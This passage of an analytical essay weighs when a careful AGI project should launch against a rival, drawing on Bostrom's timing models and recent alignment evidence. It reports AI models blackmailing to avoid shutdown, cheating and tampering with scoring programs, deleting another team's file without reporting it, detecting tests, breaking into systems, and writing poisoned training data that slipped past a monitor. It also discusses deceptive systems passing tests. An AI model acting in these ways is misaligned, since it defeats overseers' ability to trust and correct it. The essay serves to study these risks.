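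Take a project whose system would start with a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 95 per cent for its rival's, and set *k* at 0.2, which reduces the risk by about 18 per cent a year. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Yearly chance that the rival launches (*h*) | Risk at which to launch (*r*\*) | Years of research first | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 5 | 57% |
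| 1% | 4.5% | 15 | 17% |

The last column includes the chance that the rival launches while the project is still researching. In both cases, launching immediately would carry a 90 per cent risk, so even in the tighter race the project should spend five years on research. It should then launch a system with almost a one in three chance of disaster, because by then another month's delay would add as much risk as the extra research removed.

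Nobody knows the true value of *h*, and a wrong estimate raises the overall risk. If the project believes that *h* is 10 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, it launches ten years too early and faces an overall risk of 35 per cent instead of 17. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits ten years too long and faces 75 per cent instead of 57. In this example, exaggerating the race does about as much harm as understating it. Carl Shulman's warning about biased use of the race argument therefore applies to the estimate of *h*, which a project can write down and ask outsiders to check.

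It also applies to *R*, since people tend to think badly of their competitors. With *h* at 10 per cent, if the rival's system had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 95, the project should wait eight years, until its own risk had fallen to 17 per cent. This gives a careful project another reason to share its safety research, since a safer rival is good in itself and also gives everyone less reason to hurry.

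The assumption that the first launch settles everything favours launching early. If the project's AI turns out well but can't stop the rival from launching a dangerous one a year later, launching first would achieve very little. So the argument for launching early is strongest for a system powerful enough to protect the world from later ones, which is also the kind that would do the most damage if its builders got it wrong.

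The rule also assumes that the project's own actions don't affect *h*. But rivals watch each other, and a project that prepares to launch may cause others to hurry, which is why people have built models of the whole race.

### How the four positions fit the rule

People who hold the best-effort position usually think that ordinary safety work reduces *r* gradually while *R* stays high. People who want to build early systems and learn from them think that *k* is small until researchers have such systems to study. Both groups can accept the rule and disagree only about the numbers to put into it.

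Supporters of a slowdown want to lower *h*. In the example, halving *h* from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce the overall risk from 57 to 43 per cent. Doubling the speed of safety research would have the same effect, because the risk depends on *h* and *k* only through their ratio. A government might be able to both hold rivals back and speed up safety research.

The theory-first position looks like a refusal to make this kind of calculation, but it follows from the same comparison if *r* stays near 1 until the theory is complete. Suppose that a project's system has a 94 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without the theory and 5 per cent with it, while the rival's has 95 per cent. Launching early then improves humanity's chances by a single percentage point. If *c* is the yearly chance of finishing the theory, waiting pays when:

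*c* × (0.94 − 0.05) > *h* × (0.95 − 0.94)

With *h* at 10 per cent, the project should wait if its chance of finishing in any given year is at least 1 in 900. With *h* at 50 per cent, the threshold is about 1 in 180. Almost any chance of completing the theory is therefore enough to rule out an early launch, even in a desperate race. The outlook is still bleak, because with *c* at 1 per cent and *h* at 10 per cent, waiting gives humanity only about a 13 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 6 per cent for launching now.

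Nesov's emergency exception fits the rule too, because it lets a project launch when doom is otherwise almost certain and the project knows that *r* is lower than *R*.

A project that relies on serial research has to look further than a day ahead when it applies the rule. If the theory does nothing for safety until the last step is complete, then on most days research doesn't reduce *r* at all, and a day-by-day comparison would favour launching immediately. Suppose the project knows that the theory will take 20 years, and *h* is 10 per cent. It has only a 14 per cent chance of finishing before the rival launches, but waiting still gives an overall risk of 83 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for launching now. If its unfinished system had a risk of 80 per cent, launching now would be slightly better. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether imperfect safety work reduces *r* gradually,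 and on how soon researchers could finish the theory.

### Why a forecast of AGI is not a value of *h*

The forecasts that AI researchers publish would be a convenient source for *h*. Shane Legg, for example, gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in an interview (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg.

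A 65 per cent chance spread over about 13 months corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.95 a year. The project in the earlier example would badly misuse Legg's forecast if it used this rate as *h*. It would then launch after eight months, with a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that most people typically do. He expects full AGI three to six years later. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including inventing new scientific theories. Superintelligence is further along his scale. People might well be able to switch off a minimal AGI that went wrong, whereas *h* concerns the launch of something they can't recall.

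His forecast also covers every developer. If the careful project is itself one of the leading companies, part of the 65 per cent is the chance that it gets there first, which gives it no reason to hurry. Another part is the chance that a rival about as careful gets there first. A company that builds a system may also choose not to release or empower it. To get from the forecast to *h*, a project would have to estimate how likely a less careful developer is to reach a dangerous level of capability first, and then how likely that developer is to launch. Both estimates are much harder to check than the date on which an AI passes a set of tests.

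### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In the launch rule, the rival is the only reason to hurry. As *h* approaches zero, so does *r*\*, and a project without rivals would keep researching until almost no risk remained. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting does harm even if nobody else is building anything. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, he writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

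He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence turned out well, he supposes, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

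(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom told a reader on LessWrong that he meant the 97 per cent limit to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk was acceptable. The model leaves out how people feel about gambling with their lives, who gets the extra years, and the option of launching later, when the risk is lower. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

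His next model allows people to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety research reduces the risk at a constant proportional rate *k*, people now alive gain most from a launch when the risk has fallen to:

*r*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

This is the launch rule with ordinary death in the rival's place. The formulas are identical if *h* is *m*₀ and *R* is 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, which is 97 per cent again. The model gives these waiting times for three levels of starting risk:

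| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | 97% |
| 0.1% | none | none | 16.9 years | 93% |
| 1% | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

The 31.4 years corrects a misprint that a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found by recalculating the table.

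Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work and further delay adds little. If it barely improves, people die faster than the risk falls, so most of those who wait gain nothing. At rates in between, each year still buys a worthwhile amount of safety, but the work takes many years. Immediate launch can therefore be the best choice even when the system is dangerous. At 0.1 per cent progress a year, in the model, launching a system with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone is better than waiting, because there is so little prospect of a safer one.

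Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value, and some of the answers change a lot. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, people in the basic model should launch at once. If they care 3 per cent less about each successive year of the future, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, they should again launch at once. If they also value extra years less when they already have many, they should wait about four years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which seems wise.

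The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill will probably die during a long delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, it should launch somewhat earlier, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

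Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months. It then falls by 25 per cent over the following year, by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and that research reduces this risk by 5 per cent a year, to 39 per cent when AGI arrives. The best pause before full deployment is then 1.3 years, which is long enough to make the fastest safety gains and reduce the risk to about 20 per cent. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best choice in the model would be to have it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk would be 26 per cent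 instead of 20, but the benefits would come five years sooner.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A reader compared this to speeding towards the edge of a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Like Goertzel, Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from the real system. Following his advice would also require people to stop at the point where it will be hardest to do so.

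Bostrom's model contains no rival. Suppose we add one: the project reaches AGI with a 39 per cent risk and expects a careless rival, with an *R* of 95 per cent, to launch in about a year. Even when safety research is fastest, the launch rule gives a threshold of 43 per cent. The project's risk is already below that, so it would launch without pausing. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead for precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need an agreement, which developers would have to negotiate before they reached AGI.

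In another version of his model, nobody knows the true risk at first, but researchers can learn about it by testing the system. They run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk *r* fails with probability *r*. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. When AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another case, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because some systems do well enough to launch early.

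A project should therefore plan to launch when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date. This is sensible, but the model assumes that test results aren't misleading. A deceptive AI might pass every test because it understood what the tests were for, and the good results would then lower the project's estimate of *r* without lowering *r* itself.

Bostrom does not offer the paper as support for any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt military projects and drive the work towards them. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He suggests that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, so each group of leaders puts off the launch and leaves the choice to the next.

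### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's calculation leaving out future generations. Bostrom had argued for their importance for years, but here he set them aside for later work. Häggström calls the sentence that sets them aside a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of one ethical assumption. Häggström fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the conclusions literally anyway.

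In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom defended his approach by saying that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a normal way to do philosophy. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained in the same discussion that the paper often leaves out the condition its conclusions depend on. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

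Habryka also asked what the argument would have recommended to earlier generations. If a medieval king had an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would pass the 97 per cent test. Had he used it, very probably nobody alive today would have been born. This is a powerful objection to using life expectancy as the only standard, though it is less damaging to the weaker claim that deaths during a delay should count for something.

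Another reader noticed that, according to a footnote, the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the plan monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. He added that the simplest model does not account for how unequally the plan would treat people.

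Besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, even people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit observed. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. That argument works for relatives who already exist, but it leaves out grandchildren not yet born.

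Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help the patient decide. This justifies writing the paper, but it doesn't justify a company building superintelligence without the public's consent.

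Some readers thought the calculation exaggerated the harm of waiting, even for people now alive. If medicine could extend lives without AGI, or if doctors could preserve people's brains well enough for a later technology to revive them, a delay would deprive fewer people of AGI's benefits. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make it reasonable to wait longer. In one of his examples, AGI already exists and has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. The best pause in that case lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. But as one reader complained, he models the pace of safety research in great detail and never estimates how likely such medical progress is.

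The benefits might also be smaller than he assumes. Several readers doubted that everyone would get the 1,400 years. One feared that powerful people would get an AI to obey them and use it to dominate everyone else for ever. Many people might consider that worse than dying at 80, and the models don't include this outcome.

### What changes when future generations count

Even a little concern for future generations can make the recommended wait before launch much longer. A LessWrong reader added to Bostrom's waiting-time model the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait reduces the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent, and people now alive could still expect about 1,000 more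 years of life.

If future people count as much as those alive today, delay matters very little compared with the risk of extinction. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considered how utilitarians (people who want to maximise total well-being) should approach technological development, and concluded that they should try to "maximize its safety" rather than its speed. An advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Each year of delay loses a small fraction of those lives, which is a reason to hurry, but extinction would lose them all.

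Suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same amount of good each year. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of that good. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point would add a hundredth of it in expectation. That would make up for a delay of ten million years, far longer than anyone in the debate about AGI has asked for.

The launch rule shows how far the choice of values can change the answer. In each row of this table, safety research reduces the project's own risk by 10 per cent a year. The 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from another cause, such as an engineered plague, is only an example:

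| What might happen during the wait | Yearly chance | Chance that it ruins everything at stake | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reckless rival launches | 10% | 95% | 46% |
| A reckless rival launches | 1% | 95% | 8% |
| A person now alive dies of ordinary causes | 2.5% | 97% | 19% |
| Humanity dies out for some other reason | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

For the third row, "everything at stake" is one person's expected lifespan after a successful launch. For the others, it is humanity's whole future.

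Someone who cares mainly about future generations, and has no rival to worry about, should wait until the risk is around 1 per cent, while someone who cares only about people now alive should launch at 19 per cent. So Bostrom's two papers can reach opposite conclusions about delay without contradicting each other, because he counts different people's interests in each.

But concern for future generations gives a careful project no extra reason to wait while a reckless rival catches up, because the rival would destroy the future as well as the present. The first two rows are therefore the same whether or not future people count. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of launching each year, even someone willing to wait ten million years should launch at a risk of 46 per cent. *Astronomical Waste* is thus a much better argument for slowing everyone down than for having one careful project wait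 alone.

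## Does imperfect safety work count for anything?

A careful project can justify launching without the theory only if ordinary safety work makes its system appreciably less dangerous than a rival's. Legg, Fox and Sotala thought every improvement helps somewhat, while Yudkowsky and Nesov thought the risk hardly falls until a design passes a high threshold.

To see where they disagree, suppose that an AI nobody can correct might go wrong for either of two reasons. With probability *c*, it has a deep fault that present methods neither reveal nor repair. Otherwise, with probability *f*, it has an ordinary fault of the kind that researchers already know how to find and reduce. The total risk is:

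*r* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose safety work cuts *f* from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. If *c* is 10 per cent, the total risk falls from 64 to 11 per cent. If *c* is 90 per cent, the total risk falls only from 96 to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky can therefore accept every success of safety work against ordinary faults and still think it achieves very little.

If safety improves by degrees, training against one kind of misbehaviour should reduce other kinds too, and developers who work harder on safety should get better-behaved systems. If safety depends on crossing a threshold, fixes should mainly remove the symptoms that researchers measure, while new kinds of misbehaviour appear as AI becomes more capable. Good behaviour in today's systems isn't enough to refute the threshold view, because a weak AI with bad goals may gain nothing by misbehaving.

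### Does safety training carry over?

The best evidence for gradual progress comes from research on blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies, including its own, into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the behaviour to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from text about AIs, much of it science fiction.

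They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

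The researchers then tried training examples that looked much less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had no temptation of its own and no tools to act with. This worked as well as the largest set of examples that resembled the tests, and used 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

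In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found a similar pattern across ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce each failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would differ from these models in much more than size.

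In the blackmail research, training on examples that resembled the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly in this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem solved. Sonnet 4.5's scores were also suspect for another reason. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised when researchers were testing it.

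In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reports a discouraging result from a related method. It trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, and the kind of document made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about badly behaved AIs did make the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once OpenAI trained the model to reason. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which might explain why only Anthropic's results carried over.

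Anthropic's researchers don't think they have solved the problem either. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they knew were off limits.

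Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the blackmail results. Some training generalizes to situations very different from the training examples, but researchers can't reliably predict which training will. They have to train a model and test it. This is a reasonable way to improve a system while they can still retrain it, but it can't certify that a system will be safe once retraining is impossible.

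### How often models cheat

If effort improves safety, some developers' models should behave much better than others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work. In another case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

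InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the scores of several more models:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
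| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. No developer had anything like Friendly AI theory, so something short of it makes a large difference to how models behave, though the scores can't be used to identify it. Safety training probably explains part of the gap, but a model that can do a task properly also has less reason to cheat.

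Even a 0.8 per cent rate of cheating is high for an agent that works all day. If each run carries the same independent risk, the agent has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing 1,000 runs without cheating. But most cheating of this kind does limited damage that people can repair.

Other tests have found more cheating. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute tested earlier models on different tasks, so the two sets of results don't show how much models improved between July and December.

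Good behaviour can also disappear when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. Agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat also cheated on a new task 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. A developer who tested agents only one at a time would have missed most of this cheating.

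Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that petty cheating is a warning about what a model would do when more is at stake. Anthropic research from August, as described by InternetUA, offers some evidence for this, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a model that leaves other teams' files alone may still behave badly when it has much more to gain.

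### Training data that passes inspection

Developers also screen training data for material that might teach a model bad behaviour. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this safeguard by telling a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor as often as it liked, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

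The game was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The researchers can use Claude's examples to build a better monitor, which is how incremental progress should work. But Yudkowsky would have predicted this result, since a capable AI looked for a gap in a safeguard and found one. A future AI that wanted to corrupt its successor wouldn't show the researchers its examples.

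Removing suspicious data may not be enough even when nobody is trying to get past the filter. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained on answers written by another AI, the teacher. For some small sets of questions, using a different teacher removed the blackmail behaviour, but deleting the questions did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data pass the behaviour on.

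Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fiction to make them behave better, and Claude used fiction to make a model behave worse. Both results show that training can change a model's behaviour in situations very different from those in the training data. This may help people shape an AI's character with little effort, but it means they can't judge training data just by reading it. They need to know how training turns data into goals, which is close to what a theory of alignment would explain.

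### The dispute over the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

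Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a danger sign. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of 15 per cent enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from it yet, but the same process might soon produce uranium that could be used in one. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

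Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI will now advance quickly but doesn't think people should become more pessimistic about surviving it. He argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the world, and that this order is lucky for safety. He also thinks the Riemann proof is evidence against the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. Claude went from a dim but pleasant chatbot to a superhuman mathematician, and he thinks people can still trust it to work alone on their computers for weeks.

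Snider's best evidence is what Claude didn't do. It could have called the problem too hard, and he doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. It could also have broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. That example is realistic, because InternetUA writes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Snider thinks the security measures that followed would have stopped Claude, and he takes the lack of news about an attempted break-in as a sign that it didn't try. But a company might not publicise an attempt that it blocked.

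Claude's record is also worse than he implies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company says these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. The cases look more like carelessness about rules than a plan to escape, but they don't fit his picture of an AI that needs no supervision.

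The claim about a lucky order is weak too. A commenter asked Snider how research differs from acting in the real world. An AI that can work alone on a computer for weeks already has a good deal of autonomy, even without a robot body.

Another reason the proof is weak evidence of trustworthiness is that an AI with bad goals would have had to do the same honest work to succeed. A false step would have failed the check, so mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude. Most questions about whether an AI is safe have no such check.

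Williams suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, the proof is less alarming than Yudkowsky thinks, but also less reassuring than Snider thinks, because an AI with narrow abilities hasn't yet reached the point at which a sharp left turn would happen. If the ability is general, the danger is closer, and Claude's good behaviour is stronger evidence of safety. So the proof can't be both very good evidence for safety and a minor advance in capability.

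Another commenter thinks the right response depends on how hard alignment is. If it's about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can prove the hypothesis is excellent news. But he suspects that only a weak kind of alignment is possible, which will fail the first time a superintelligence really wants it to. That amounts to a very high value of *c*, and he admits that his view rests on intuition rather than an argument.

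### From systems people can correct to one they can't

Williams recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computers to do it. Claude proved the hypothesis without trying to do anything similar. But it had no means of taking over the solar system, so its behaviour is little evidence of what an AI with those means would do.

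*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can run as many tests as they like in safe situations, but they need to know what the AI will do in dangerous ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. Most safety tests are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world well is more like showing the network a two-pronged wooden fork, backlit and seen from underneath a glass table.

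A network that fails to recognise a fork has no reason to hide the fact, while an AI with bad goals might behave well precisely because people could otherwise correct it. Suppose you think a new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe even when nobody can correct it, and that a safe AI would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous AI would pass with probability *p*, then:

P(safe | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × *p*)

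| How often a dangerous AI would pass | Chance that it is safe after a pass | Chance that it is safe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | under 1% |
| 80% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

When dangerous AIs pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass hardly changes the odds that an AI is safe, though a failure still lowers them a good deal. When they pass as often as safe ones do, neither result changes the odds. In the middle row, ten independent passes would raise the chance of safety to 38 per cent. But if a dangerous AI passes because it knows that developers would retrain it for failing, the same reason explains all ten passes, and together they provide little more evidence of safety than one.

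Developers also select for faults their tests miss, because they keep changing a model until it passes those tests. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic trained models on scenarios similar to its blackmail test.

Passing is still some evidence of safety, as long as dangerous systems would sometimes fail. Today's models misbehave openly, in one case in more than 60 per cent of runs. A model that was skilfully hiding its goals would surely do better. For models like these, *p* is probably well below 95 per cent, so the differences between their scores are informative.

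The experiments could also have shown that training an AI to give good advice does not change how it acts. People who expect gradual progress would then have had little reason to hope that present methods could shape a more powerful AI. But they were right about the cases researchers could check, and developers will probably build the next systems in much the same way.

But this evidence gets weaker as models improve. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can think through a test privately is more likely to pass it for the wrong reasons. So *p* will probably be highest for the systems people most need to know about.

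Some researchers think well of present models and are still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, says it would be a close call whether to trust the future to the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus or to those of an average human. That is high praise by the standard Yudkowsky set in 2004, but Hubinger remains very worried about the alignment of future systems.

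### What would change people's minds

Another fall in cheating rates probably wouldn't change Yudkowsky's estimate of *c*, since it concerns ordinary faults. He should lower his estimate if researchers repeatedly made correct predictions about how some new training would affect a more capable model in situations unlike any it had trained on, including when readings of the model's internal activity showed that it didn't suspect a test. The researchers would then evidently understand how training shapes goals.

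People who expect gradual progress should be most troubled if researchers found hidden bad goals in a model that had passed every behavioural test. Their view would also be weaker if the methods that stopped the blackmail worked less well on larger models. Anthropic has used these methods on every main Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

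Many safeguards might also fail at about the same level of AI ability. The essay *Returning to ARC* notes that even optimists usually expect monitoring and similar methods to fail once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and it could be before AI is superhuman in every domain.

Both sides should write down now what would persuade them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that, 20 years ago, his sceptical colleagues said they would worry about AI when agents broke out of containment, hacked websites together and solved famous mathematical problems. By September 2026 all of this had happened. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that many people responded by inventing reasons why it didn't count. Yudkowsky did better, because years in advance he had named the Riemann hypothesis as a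 warning sign of dangerous ability, though not of bad goals. Believers in a threshold should also say what they expect to see below it. If they always place it just above the newest system, no evidence from AIs that people can still correct will ever count against their view.

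## Can the theory be finished in time?

If safety depends on crossing a threshold, a careful project's best hope is to finish the theory of Friendly AI (FAI) before a rival launches. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a reason to expect that the project won't finish in time. He thought the theory needed a long chain of insights, each building on the one before, so extra researchers could do little to speed it up. Careless builders could assemble an AI from pieces that many people develop in parallel, and they would also gain more from raw computing power. He concluded that slow economic growth was probably good news, and he would have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

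### Why extra researchers may not help

Engineers who split computing jobs among processors use a formula called Amdahl's law, which works just as well for people. Suppose that a share *s* of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and that *N* workers can divide up the rest. Compared with one worker, they finish faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

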